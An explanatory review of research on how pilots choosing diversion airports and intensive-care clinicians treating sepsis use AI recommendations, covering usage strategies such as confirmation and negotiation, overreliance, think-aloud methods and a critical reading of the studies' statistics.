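# How operators use AI advice in time-critical decisions, and how well verbal reports capture it

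## Why the same decision can hide different uses of advice

An AI decision support system is a computer program that helps a person choose what to do, often by proposing an answer. Researchers study these systems in aviation, hospitals and emergency services, where mistakes can have serious consequences and people often have little time. Much of this research is about whether people follow the advice and whether they do better with it. Researchers also study how the advice enters the decision, mostly by having people think aloud while deciding or by interviewing them afterwards.

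In an invented example, two pilots land at the same airport on an AI system's recommendation but use the advice differently. They are flying over the same stretch of country on different days when a passenger has a heart attack, and each has to divert (land somewhere other than the planned destination). The AI system on each pilot's tablet ranks the airports within reach and puts the same one first both times. Ines, the first pilot, has been monitoring the airports along the route and chose this one ten minutes earlier in case of an emergency. Seeing it at the top makes her more confident, and she turns towards it. Paul, the second pilot, had no plan. He reads the top recommendation, checks for reasons not to land there, finds that the runway is long enough and the weather is decent, and turns towards it too.

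Suppose the system had put a worse airport first. Ines could have compared it with her own choice and asked why the two differed. Paul, with only the list, might have noticed a problem that showed up in its columns, but he would have had to think unprompted of anything the system left out, such as a lack of free parking stands. But if Ines's own plan had been bad and the system had agreed with it, she would have become more confident in her mistake. The two pilots are open to different errors, even though the record of where they landed is the same for both.

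A *recommendation* is an action or option that the system puts forward as the answer to the whole decision, unlike a warning about one wet runway. A *usage strategy* is how a person uses a recommendation or other AI output to make a decision, whatever the final choice. Paul used the recommendation as a *starting point*, which means he started with the recommended option and then checked it. Ines used it as *confirmation*. She already had a choice in mind and became more confident because the recommendation matched it. Other strategies include bargaining with the system and falling back on its answer when one's own ideas fail.

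Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) relate the contrast to the direction of a pilot's reasoning in *Beyond Recommendations*, a study of airline pilots making simulated diversions. In *forward reasoning*, a pilot works from the facts of the situation towards a decision, while in *backward reasoning* the pilot starts with a proposed decision and looks for facts that might support or refute it. They consider backward reasoning riskier because a pilot who starts with the system's answer is less likely to think of factors the system leaves out.

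That risk is one form of *overreliance*, which means following AI advice, or staying within its limits, when doing so leads to a worse decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a narrower definition, in which people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. That definition works well for tasks with known correct answers. But diversions often have no objectively correct answer, and a pilot can decide badly by overlooking something the system didn't account for, so the wider definition fits them better.

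### Outcomes and processes

Where a pilot lands and how long she takes to decide are *outcome measures*. *Process measures* describe how she reached her decision: which airports she considered, in what order, what she checked and what made her stop checking. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022), a guide written for the US Army, recommends combining several kinds of measure and warns against inferring the process from the outcome. A pilot can perform a task correctly without having noticed and understood the relevant information.

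The simplest outcome measure of advice-taking is *concordance*, the share of decisions that match the AI's recommendation, whether or not the AI influenced them. Suppose nine of ten pilots land at the airport an AI recommends. Concordance is 90%, but if eight of ten similar pilots without AI choose the same airport, the advice has raised the total by about one. In one of the emergencies that Zhang and colleagues simulated, seven of the eight pilots without AI chose the airport that the system recommended to others. Raees and Papangelis point out more generally that agreement with an AI does not show how its advice influenced the person.

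A comparison group helps measure the advice's net effect on choices, but it does not distinguish Ines's strategy from Paul's. Testing the system only on cases where it is right does not distinguish them either, because both strategies then lead to good outcomes. The difference shows when the recommendation is poor, which is rare with a good system.

Researchers were criticizing the focus on outcomes before the current wave of AI. In *Decision Making in Action*, edited by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly observed that decision research had typically compared people's choices with an ideal solution, which gives few clues to the psychological processes behind those choices. They wanted research on experienced people in real settings, and they named eight features of such settings that laboratory work tended to ignore, including unclear problems, shifting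 goals, high stakes and time stress.

### Deciding when time is short

A task is time-critical when delay makes the outcome worse, as when a fire spreads, a patient deteriorates or fuel runs down. This is different from how fast someone decides. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) distinguished the two, since a commander may decide quickly because the choice is easy, or take a long time over an urgent one. They rated time pressure on a four-point scale: stable incident, possible escalation, imminent loss of control, and threat to life.

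Airlines try to prevent hasty decisions with a fixed sequence of steps. *Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023) describes FOR-DEC, which is widely used in Germany: facts, options, risks and benefits, a deliberate pause (the dash), then decision, execution and check. It also describes a diversion that went badly. On Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 from Crete to Hanover, the landing gear failed to retract fully, which raised fuel consumption. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried for Vienna, probably because it suited the airline better, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway. But working through every FOR-DEC step takes time, and a pilot quoted in *Beyond Recommendations* said that sometimes "you only have fuel for half an hour".

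The psychologist Gary Klein's *recognition-primed decision model*, which grew out of the 1988 study, describes what experts do when they cannot work through every step. Klein and two colleagues interviewed 26 fire officers, with 23 years' experience on average, about difficult incidents they had handled. They identified 156 decision points, moments when more than one course of action existed. They found signs that the officer had compared two or more options side by side in fewer than 12% of cases, although they had expected to hear about hard choices between options. In over 80%, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar kind and knew the usual response. By the officers' own estimates, about 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

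In the model, recognizing the kind of situation gives the commander realistic goals, cues to watch, expectations about what should happen next, and a typical action. The commander then imagines carrying out that action in the current situation. If it works, the commander does it; if it nearly works, the commander adapts it; if it fails, the commander tests the next most typical action the same way. When events don't match the expectations, the commander reassesses what kind of situation it is. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, calls this process a blend of intuition and analysis, with fast pattern matching followed by conscious mental simulation. The commander is looking for the first workable option, which need not be the best one.

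One officer in the 1988 study had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging on the metal supports of a sign. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. She was face down, so he imagined turning her over, but rejected the idea because of the danger to her and his crew. A rescue strap had the same problem, and he could not find a simple way to use it differently. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters wear on ladders, which can fasten from behind, and sent for one. This took him less than a minute, and he never compared one device with another. The belt was too big and she slipped through it, but luckily a ladder crew below caught her. He realised only afterwards that a rope would have been better.

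The model rests on officers' recollections, and 13 of the 32 incidents were more than a year old. When an officer could name no alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might have done or suggested options themselves, so some of the "decision points" are partly the researchers' construction. But the interviewers also pressed for deliberate comparison first and accepted another description only when they could not get one, which should have worked against the result they reported. In the 1993 volume, Klein concedes that commanders may have compared options unconsciously or reported unreliably, but his reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever thinks so settles little. Later research on chess players found that the first moves they thought of were much better than chance, which supports the claim that an expert's first idea is usually good but does not show that experts never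 compare options. The broad picture has held up well enough that *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), a recent review, repeats that under time pressure practised people lean on pattern recognition and memory, while novices weigh many alternatives.

A recommendation can enter this process in at least two places. It can arrive after the expert has recognised the situation and thought of an option, and then it confirms or challenges that option. It can also replace the expert's own first option, and she then tests it as she would have tested her own. From outside, this may look the same as recognition-primed decision-making, in which the expert also takes one option and asks what could go wrong with it. But an option from the top of a list may lack the expectations and relevant cues that come with one from her own experience. So the habit of testing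 a single option, which serves experts well with their own ideas, could plausibly serve them worse with a machine's.

Time pressure may make that substitution more likely. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance services, cites research in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to observe the situation beforehand. Training does not fully protect against this. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, notes that its clinicians are still subject to cognitive biases despite their expertise in high-risk decisions under time pressure.

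### Why a strategy may go unreported

Researchers ask people to describe their thinking to find out what place the recommendation had in the decision. In a *concurrent think-aloud*, the person says her thoughts while doing the task. In a *retrospective report*, she describes them afterwards, from memory or prompted by a recording. Interviews usually produce retrospective reports. For realistic simulations, Roth and colleagues favour a debrief straight after the scenario, because it avoids interrupting the task and the events are still fresh. Researchers then label the transcript with *codes*, which they assign by a stated rule, and count strategies by *decision instance*, meaning one person making one decision in one case. Eye tracking can add evidence, but Roth and colleagues point out that it shows only that a person looked at information, not that she took it in.

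While thinking aloud, Paul and Ines might use the same words to name the airport, say that the runway and weather are fine, and announce that they are going there. Neither mentions the recommendation, so a careful coder cannot assign either of them a strategy for using it. The strategy might be missing for three different reasons.

A person may never have been aware of what prompted a decision. In the fire study, one officer was spraying what he took to be the heart of a house fire. The water had less effect than it should have, the room grew very hot and strangely quiet, and he ordered his crew out without knowing why. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He attributed the order to a "sixth sense". The researchers inferred that he was prompted by a mismatch: the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit any familiar pattern. They add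 that people who decide by matching patterns may well be unable to explain the basis for a decision. If a name at the top of a list can influence a pilot's choice in the same unnoticed way, the pilot will be unable to report that influence, however willing they are to talk.

An operator may know how they used the advice but not say so. A pilot who is flying, reading and talking at once will leave things out, which may include anything that seems too obvious to mention or sounds like letting the machine decide.

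The person may also have known at the time how they used the advice, but since forgotten. This is mainly a problem for retrospective reports, and a choice that took half a minute leaves little to remember. According to the researchers, the fire officers remembered their hardest incidents vividly, but they had trouble estimating how long each decision had taken.

Klein and colleagues treated memory and access to one's own thinking as separate problems. They also described the risk of reconstruction, where people tell an interviewer what they think the interviewer wants to hear. This can fill a gap in the report with a plausible story, which makes the gap harder to find.

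People's accounts of how they used AI advice can have gaps because they left something unsaid, forgot it, or never had access to it, and studies do not always distinguish these causes. Zhang and colleagues warn that their counts of strategies may be too low, because pilots could have used a strategy without saying anything that revealed it. They add that some uses of the AI were "more subconscious" and so less likely to come up in speech. That could describe a pilot who could not have reported the strategy, or one who could have and did not. Each cause needs a different remedy. A well-placed question might recover what someone left unsaid, and an earlier interview or a replayed recording might recover what someone forgot. If the person never had access to the strategy, questions will produce silence or a guess, and the evidence has to come from behaviour, such as whether the choice changes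 when the recommendation does.

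## How pilots used recommendations when choosing an airport

Paul and Ines are fictional, but both resemble pilots studied by Zhang and colleagues, who had 32 airline pilots each work through three simulated diversions, for a total of 96 decisions. Each pilot used one of four versions of a tablet aid, with eight pilots per version. The researchers expected recommendations to make pilots reason backward, from the proposed airport to the facts. They wanted to know whether an aid that helped earlier in the flight would keep pilots reasoning forward.

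The pilots came from four German airlines. Thirty were first officers and two were captains. They had a median of 2,500 flying hours but had carried out a median of only 1.5 diversions, because diversions are rare. They flew an Airbus A320 on a desktop simulator with the tablet beside it, thought aloud, and announced which airport they would divert to, without having to fly there. Airliners have two pilots, but each participant flew alone, partly because pairs would have been too hard to recruit.

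### Four versions of one table

Every version had a map and a table of the surrounding airports, with columns for runway, weather, services, flying time and remaining fuel. The *baseline* version had only these. The table appeared once the emergency began, with the nearest airport at the top.

The *recommendations* version also appeared only in an emergency. The system ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended. Yellow cells showed criteria an airport barely met, and red cells showed criteria it failed. Pilots could edit the criteria. The *continuous hints* version showed a table from the start of the flight, sorted by flying time, with coloured cells flagging possible problems such as a wet runway. It never recommended an airport. In an emergency, the pilot selected what had happened and the colours changed accordingly. For example, a crosswind of 16 knots may be no concern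 normally but critical with an engine out. The *combined* version gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The idea for the hints came from earlier interviews. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang and colleagues showed eight pilots two clickable mock-ups, one that recommended airports and one that only flagged problems. The pilots' answers made clear that a diversion decision starts long before the emergency, because pilots monitor their surroundings and always have a backup plan during normal flight.

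The recommendations did not come from machine learning. The researchers wrote a scoring function and tuned it by hand. For an airport $a$ it computes

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i(a)$$

where $s_i(a)$ is the airport's subscore on criterion $i$, such as fuel left on arrival, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion. Each subscore follows straight lines joined at an angle, so that missing a criterion costs more than exceeding it earns. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that missing a target by one minute costs three points, beating it by one minute earns one, and the weights are equal. An airport that beats the fuel target by ten minutes and misses the flying-time target by ten scores 10 − 30 = −20. It ranks below an airport that only just meets both targets, which scores 0.

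Zhang and colleagues argue that with so many criteria, a pilot would find it as hard to see why an airport ranked first as with an opaque neural network. This is slightly overstated, since the colours show which criteria an airport fails, but nobody could have worked out the ranking in their head. Researchers still use multi-criteria ranking to choose alternate airports, and Djartov (2026) combines it with AI in *Interpretable AI-Enhanced Multi-Criteria Decision-Making for Time-Critical Emergency Applications*. The most important property of the sum for the experiment is that it omits any factor without a column, however the pilot edits the criteria.

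### Three emergencies

In the first scenario, an engine failed as the aircraft climbed out of Geneva on the way to London. The system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a large and well-equipped airport, and the researchers added a crosswind at Geneva to make Paris easier to accept. They made this first recommendation a good one because they wanted pilots to start by trusting the system, since a real one would be right most of the time.

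The second scenario is a heart attack on a flight from Tenerife to Munich, far out over the sea. The system recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. Four pilots in a focus group had said they would rather stay in Europe and fly to Faro or back to Tenerife, so the researchers expected resistance, but 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro but chose Casablanca because it was about ten minutes closer. The scenario therefore provides little evidence of how pilots treat a recommendation they dislike.

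In the third scenario, the system's recommendation could mislead pilots because it didn't account for traffic. About an hour before landing in Hamburg, on a flight from Egypt, the pilot learned that a power cut had closed the airport. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and in the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover filled up. The table had no column for traffic. The researchers had told pilots that the AI used only the data in the table and had encouraged them to think beyond it, and the focus group had raised traffic without prompting. Berlin was a sound alternative, but the system left it off its list of recommendations because the weather there was slightly worse. Pilots who asked what the company wanted were told that it would accept Hanover, Berlin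 or Düsseldorf.

### Fifteen patterns

Zhang and colleagues sorted the pilots' actions by the steps of FOR-DEC, which Hans-Jürgen Hörmann described in 1994. In the Hamburg case, the facts are the closure and the fuel on board, and the options are the airports within reach. Several pilots said that some airlines have them fill in nearly the same table by hand. The study ended at the decision, so it did not show whether pilots would later have noticed and corrected a mistake.

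Three of the patterns concern which options a pilot considered. These could be the first few airports in the table (O1), only the first (O2), or airports the pilot found without relying on the table's order (O3), for instance by sorting on a column, looking for familiar airports or asking what the company preferred. The table listed the recommended airports first in the versions with recommendations and the nearest airports first in the other two.

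The other twelve patterns are strategies for choosing between the options. They cover both weighing the options and deciding, because the researchers could not always tell those steps apart in what pilots said.

| Code | Strategy | What the pilot did |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Narrow down | Compared the options carefully and ruled them out one by one |
| S2 | Recognise the best | Saw at once which option was best and concentrated on it |
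| S3 | Check the first option | Considered only the first option and looked for anything against it |
| S4 | Confirm the first is best | Considered only the first option and glanced at the others to make sure |
| S5 | Check one after another | Checked the first option and moved to the next if something was wrong |
| S6 | Use a prepared plan | Reached a decision quickly from a plan made in normal flight |
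| S7 | Refine awareness | Added the details of the emergency to a picture already formed |
| S8 | Look for no highlights | Leaned towards airports without coloured warnings |
| S9 | No highlights as confirmation | Had a choice in mind and felt surer because it had no warnings |
| S10 | Recommendation as confirmation | Had a choice in mind and felt surer because the system recommended it |
| S11 | Recommendation as fallback | Tried their own options first and took the recommendation when none satisfied |
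| S12 | Negotiate | Edited the criteria to see how the recommendations changed |

Paul used the starting-point strategies, which are checking the first option (S3) and confirming that it is best (S4). In S3 the pilot asks whether anything is wrong with the airport, and in S4 whether any other airport is clearly better. A pilot can answer both questions using only the table, so Hanover would pass either test. One pilot who used the combined version snapped his fingers as he described how tempting an instant answer was: "ah okay, if it says so, then we'll take Hanover".

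However, S3 and S4 do not require AI. Zhang and colleagues list them among the general strategies because a pilot can also check the nearest airport in a plain table. They involve a recommendation only when the first row contains one.

With confirmation (S10), the pilot makes their own choice first, as Ines did. Some pilots deliberately ignored the recommendations until they had decided. A captain compared this to good cockpit practice, where he avoids giving his own view first because the first officer would probably just agree. Other pilots suggested that the system show its recommendations only after they had made up their minds. But if the pilot plans from the same table that the system uses for its ranking, confirmation is weaker than an independent second opinion, because both may miss anything the table leaves out.

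Three pilots used the recommendation as a fallback (S11) when Hamburg closed, two with the recommendations version and one with the combined version. They first generated options themselves, reasoning forward, and then took the machine's option, so they fit poorly into a simple split between forward and backward reasoning. The record of choices does not distinguish them from pilots who took the top row straight away.

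Negotiation (S12) also occurred three times in that scenario, with the same split between versions. Doctors can accept part of a treatment recommendation, but pilots have to accept or reject an airport as a whole, so they negotiated over the criteria instead. Some pilots disagreed with the preset values. Others were surprised that their favourite was missing and relaxed criteria they thought unimportant until it appeared, then took its appearance as confirmation. This is somewhat circular, but it does make the pilot decide which criterion to waive, and why. One pilot could not get his airport recommended whatever he changed, which made him reconsider. Zhang and colleagues consider this the only clear case in the think-aloud sessions where a recommendation usefully challenged a pilot's own idea.

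### Urgency and preparation

Pilots tended to consider only the first recommended airport after the heart attack, which was extremely urgent, and the first few after the engine failure, which was moderately urgent. When Hamburg closed, which was not urgent, they tended to consider options of their own. Several pilots attributed these differences to the time available in their exit interviews.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate urgency. The emergencies differed in many other ways. For example, the nearest airport was an obvious candidate in one but of no special interest in another. All 32 pilots also met the emergencies in the same order, so the effect of urgency can't be separated from that of growing familiarity, which can also matter. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang's (2025) doctoral dissertation, summarises an online experiment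 in which 47 people judged professions from short biographies with AI advice. They agreed with the AI more often as the 50 tasks went on. Three diversions are far fewer than 50 tasks, but the pilots with recommendations had already received two sensible ones when they reached the Hanover trap.

Preparation affected pilots' choices most after the heart attack. Pilots who could watch the table during normal flight had often already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened. When it did, those with the hints version used their plan (S6), and those with the combined version often found that the recommendation confirmed it (S10). Pilots who saw recommendations without that preparation were more likely to take the top one and check it (S3 and S4). Those with the plain table tended to look at the first few airports.

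Pilots easily lost the advantage of preparing. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reorient themselves. When Hamburg closed, they had prepared for the wrong problem, because they had been looking for somewhere to land quickly and now needed somewhere convenient near Hamburg.

### Whether recommendations cause backward reasoning

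In a 2021 position paper, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann argued that people given a recommendation have to review an answer they had no part in producing, as well as make the decision. This extra task is the proposed mechanism for backward reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the strategy counts that recommendations prompt backward reasoning and continuous hints help pilots reason forward, as they had hypothesized. The table below shows the options that pilots considered for the engine failure and the airport closure. Each row covers eight pilots, and a pilot can appear under more than one heading.

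| Version | Engine failure: first few | Engine failure: only first | Engine failure: own options | Closure: first few | Closure: only first | Closure: own options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Recommendations | 8 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Continuous hints | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Combined | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

After the engine failure, all eight pilots with the recommendations version considered the first few rows of the table, as did five of the eight baseline pilots, whose table had no recommendations. The researchers describe the first group as taking the recommendations as a starting point, but position in the list could account for most of the pattern, since people read lists from the top. If the version had made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about one time in ten.

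The difference between recommendations and continuous hints, eight pilots against three, is much less likely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues rely on this comparison, but the pilots with hints had no recommendations and had been looking at the table for several minutes before the engine failed. Either difference could explain why they used their own options more.

The airport closure is better evidence that recommendations draw attention. Eleven of the 16 pilots who had recommendations considered the first few rows, compared with two of the 16 who did not, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance. A habit of starting at the top of a table cannot alone explain this, because both groups had tables. But the system's ranking may have put more relevant airports at the top than a list of the nearest airports did, since the nearest ones had no special appeal when nobody was in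 a hurry. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving both groups the system's ranking and showing only one group that the top airports were recommended.

Recommendations could draw pilots' attention strongly without making them reason backward. All 16 pilots with recommendations also generated their own options when Hamburg closed, and the counts do not show which came first. A pilot gets the same two codes whether they think of Berlin before or after looking at Hanover. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying they could not tell from the think-aloud records whether recommendations had influenced pilots differently in the recommendations and combined versions. Their hypothesis may well be right, and the greater use of S3 and S4 after the heart attack fits it, but the counts do not establish it.

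### Who overlooked the traffic at Hanover

The pilots' choices when Hamburg closed are firmer evidence that the recommendations influenced them. Six of the eight pilots with the recommendations version chose Hanover without considering traffic. So did four with continuous hints, three with the combined version and one at baseline. The researchers told any pilot who brought up traffic that Hanover was running out of room, and none of those pilots went there.

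They compared each AI version with the baseline using Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups because it counts possible arrangements directly. Between them, the baseline and recommendations groups had 16 pilots, of whom seven overlooked the traffic and chose Hanover. If the version made no difference, any seven of the 16 were equally likely to be the ones who did so, and there are 11,440 ways to pick seven from 16. In 224 of them, six come from the recommendations group and one from the baseline group. In another eight, all seven come from the recommendations group. So the probability of a result at least this lopsided is

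$$p = \frac{224 + 8}{11{,}440} \approx 0.020$$

This test is one-sided, so it counts only results in the direction the researchers predicted. Counting equally extreme results in the opposite direction doubles the p-value to about 0.04. The researchers also made three comparisons, one for each AI version, without correcting for this. The simplest correction multiplies the smallest one-sided p-value by three, giving about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The uncorrected p-values were 0.14 for hints and 0.28 for the combined version.

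The pilots with recommendations were six times as likely as the baseline pilots to make the error, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39.18, which is from almost no difference to a nearly fortyfold increase in risk. The recommendations probably led some pilots to Hanover, but eight pilots per group are too few to show how strong the effect is.

The measure also combines two things, failing to think of traffic and choosing Hanover. Two baseline pilots did not give traffic as a reason but preferred Berlin because it was closer, so they avoided the trap without noticing it. Five pilots gave traffic as a reason at baseline, two with recommendations, three with hints and five with the combined version. The difference between baseline and recommendations was in the direction the researchers expected, but it could easily be due to chance (one-sided p of about 0.16).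 Part of the effect may therefore have come from recommendations making Hanover more attractive, rather than from their stopping pilots from thinking of traffic.

Two pilots with the recommendations version thought of traffic, and both were among the three in their group who had set the recommendations aside. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that independent, forward reasoning helped them think of factors missing from the table. It may have, but the three chose to ignore the recommendations, and pilots who do that might have thought of traffic anyway. Of the eight pilots with the combined version, six considered the first few rows and five thought of traffic, so at least three did both, and looking at recommendations evidently does not prevent a pilot from thinking about what they leave out.

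Choices made with the hints version are even harder to explain by backward reasoning, because half of its users chose Hanover although the system had recommended nothing. The researchers suspect that the display's colours influenced them. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, with braking described as "medium to good", and the system marked this in red. Baseline pilots saw the same words without the colour and either dismissed them briefly or didn't mention them. Many pilots with the AI versions found the red hard to ignore even though they judged the braking uncritical. One pilot who used the hints version said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good", and explained that this was why she had looked at Hanover. A system can evidently influence a pilot's choice without recommending anything, even by highlighting something the pilot considers uncritical.

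In his dissertation, Zhang states the results with fewer reservations. He writes that the recommendations version pushed pilots into backward reasoning, and that pilots with hints or the combined version were more likely to see past the system's limits. The second claim depends on comparing the AI versions with each other, which the published tests did not do. The same one-sided test gives p-values of about 0.30 for recommendations against hints and 0.16 for recommendations against the combined version. The groups fell in the order he predicted, but differences this large between groups of eight are common by chance.

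### How long the decisions took

The researchers timed each decision from when the pilot opened the aid, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot announced an airport. Pilots did not decide faster with recommendations than with hints, although the researchers had expected them to.

After the engine failure, pilots were quicker with all three AI versions than with the plain table. On average, recommendations saved 85 seconds (p = 0.066), hints 99 seconds (p = 0.025) and the combined version 119 seconds (p = 0.006). These p-values are adjusted for multiple comparisons, unlike those for Hanover. When Hamburg closed, there was no hurry, and the versions did not differ detectably.

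After the heart attack, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with recommendations alone. Zhang and colleagues explain this with their theory that the prepared pilots needed only a confirmation, while the others had to review an airport they had not been thinking about. They call the difference statistically significant, but only at a threshold of 0.1 (p = 0.073), and the confidence interval runs from about 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. A pilot who had used the plain table and had not seen the timings gave a similar explanation. He predicted that people would want to question the computer, decide for themselves and use everything at once, and would "need ages to figure it all out".

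The timing also favoured preparation because it excluded the minutes that pilots with hints had spent studying the table beforehand. This is appropriate for a patient having a heart attack, because only delays after the emergency begins can harm the patient. But it is an incomplete measure of mental effort, since the combined version may have moved some of the work to a quieter part of the flight without reducing the total.

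### Strategies that pilots did not mention

Zhang and colleagues based their counts on transcripts, with screen recordings for context, so the counts could easily miss the "more subconscious" uses of AI that they suspected. They could have missed many in the engine failure, where all 16 pilots who had recommendations chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, which the system ranked first. Only one of these pilots received any of the three codes for using a recommendation (S10 to S12), and that was for confirmation.

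The recommendation may have done little more than put a good airport at the top of the table. Of the 16 pilots without recommendations, 14 chose the same airport. Many pilots may also have felt reassured to see their choice marked, but not mentioned it because they thought it unimportant or were unaware of it. The study had no independent measure that could distinguish these possibilities. The researchers recorded sound and the tablet's screen but did not track the pilots' eyes. They asked about strategy in an interview after all three scenarios, not after each decision. Each pilot met each emergency once, with one version, so it is unknown whether a particular pilot would have chosen differently under other advice. The data do not test "more subconscious" as an explanation for the gap in the records.

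Pilots' silence can also be interpreted in more than one way. When baseline pilots didn't mention the wet runway in Berlin, the researchers took this as a sign that it didn't bother them, but they suggested that pilots who didn't mention how they used the AI were using it partly subconsciously. Both interpretations are reasonable in context, but silence alone doesn't show which is right.

The gaps probably also differ by strategy. A pilot who negotiates has to tap the screen, so the recording shows the edit even if the pilot says nothing. Confirmation needs no tap, and neither does glancing at the top row and then deciding. If the counts are too low, these two strategies are probably the most undercounted, and confirmation may have been more common than the figures suggest.

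The group's later work does not fill these gaps. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) return to the pilot comparison to argue that generative AI should help people with the hard parts of a task instead of handing them a finished solution. The 2025 and 2026 publications listed on Zhang's university page, *Tony Zhang*, include work on AI support for complex decisions and on digital artists' views of AI feedback, but no new experiment with pilots.

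## How intensive-care clinicians adopt, adapt or reject advice

Doctors can follow part of a recommendation and change the rest, unlike pilots choosing an airport. Two think-aloud studies led by Venkatesh Sivaraman looked at how intensive-care clinicians respond to AI advice on treating sepsis. The 2023 study grouped clinicians by how they used the advice, and the 2026 study traced how the AI affected individual thoughts.

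Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It often lowers blood pressure, which clinicians raise with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs such as norepinephrine), or both. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, so clinicians may later give diuretics to remove it. Vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Guidelines leave much of the balance between these treatments to clinicians' judgement, and nobody can be sure afterwards whether a different choice would have been better for a particular patient.

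The two think-aloud studies are better evidence of how clinicians combine advice with their own judgement than of what they do when rushed, because neither strictly timed decisions that are urgent at the bedside. In the 2023 study, clinicians took 20 to 50 minutes to work through four patients over Zoom and complete a short interview. In the 2026 study, sessions took 30 to 45 minutes, and clinicians imagined that they were preparing for morning rounds. The simulation in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* was closer to a working shift. Physicians examined a mannequin, then an experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked them what to prescribe for the next hour.

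### Four groups of clinicians

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) recruited 24 clinicians from one US hospital system for *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior doctors in the unit. Six were advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, and three were fellows, who are doctors in specialist training. Using real patients' records, each clinician made one decision without AI and then three with it.

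The advice came from a replica of the AI Clinician, a 2018 model trained on past hospital records. The model sorts patients into 750 states and recommends, for each state, the one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses that it estimates will lead to the best survival. To challenge the participants' judgement, the researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients. They then grouped the participants based on their transcripts.

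| Group | Clinicians | How they used the AI across three decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It had no visible effect on any decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They took some parts of a recommendation and rejected, changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | They either took the whole recommendation or decided alone |
| Trust | 2 | They took at least part of the recommendation every time |

Negotiation here means partial acceptance. In 14 of the negotiators' 36 decisions, they agreed with the AI about fluids or vasopressors but not both. In 12 decisions, some of them among those 14, they addressed the suggested dose, usually to reject it. Others agreed with the treatment but not its timing. One doctor had no objection to a small dose of norepinephrine, but would start with fluids and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids didn't work.

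Some of the disagreement about doses came from how the model's dose levels were set. Past doses were divided into groups of roughly equal size, and since most four-hour periods involved little fluid, the middle level was only 75 millilitres. One doctor said that giving so little was "like sprinkling water on her". Clinicians might have had less to negotiate if the model had recommended ordinary doses.

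In 12 of the 36 decisions, some of which are also counted above, the negotiators considered how ill the patient was. They were more willing to accept advice that contradicted their own view when the patient looked stable than when the patient was deteriorating. One negotiator would have given fluids but was comfortable with the AI's advice to give vasopressors, saying, "I think it's a coin toss anyway".

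The three clinicians in the "consider" group let the AI decide when they were unsure, which happened in three of their nine decisions. One of them said, "We can do what the AI recommends," but confidently dismissed its advice on another patient. Both clinicians in the "trust" group were attendings, as were five of the seven who ignored the AI, so seniority does not obviously explain the groups. The "trust" group included only two people making six decisions, which is weak evidence for a separate category.

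The group names describe people, so they can give a misleading picture of decisions. Negotiators were the largest group, but half of their 36 decisions showed no influence from the AI. The same was true of all 21 decisions in the "ignore" group and six in the "consider" group, so the AI had no visible influence on 45 of the 72 decisions.

"Ignore" means only that nothing in the transcript showed the AI affecting the decision. In three of the 21 decisions in this group, the clinician never mentioned the recommendation, although it was clearly displayed and they knew it was there. They may have read it and dismissed it, paid it no attention, or been influenced by it without noticing.

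Other clinicians in the group described an effect on their confidence. One said that the AI "made me feel better about that decision", and another that it "made me question more than I would've". Zhang and colleagues would probably have coded the first remark as confirmation, which they count as a way of using a recommendation. The same behaviour can therefore count as use in one study and as ignoring the AI in another.

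### Choices with and without the AI

The researchers also compared clinicians' choices with and without the AI. For both fluids and vasopressors, clinicians could start or increase treatment, stop or decrease it, or leave it unchanged. A decision counted as fully concordant if it matched the AI's direction on both treatments, even if the clinician rejected the recommended dose. Full concordance was about 42% with the AI (roughly 30 of 72 decisions) and 33% without it (roughly 8 of 24), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

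When participants saw the AI's advice, their agreement with the choice that most attendings made without AI fell from 63% to 50%. But only six of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from that choice fully matched the AI's advice. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the AI may have moved people away from the typical treatment but not all the way to its recommendation, which would fit with negotiation.

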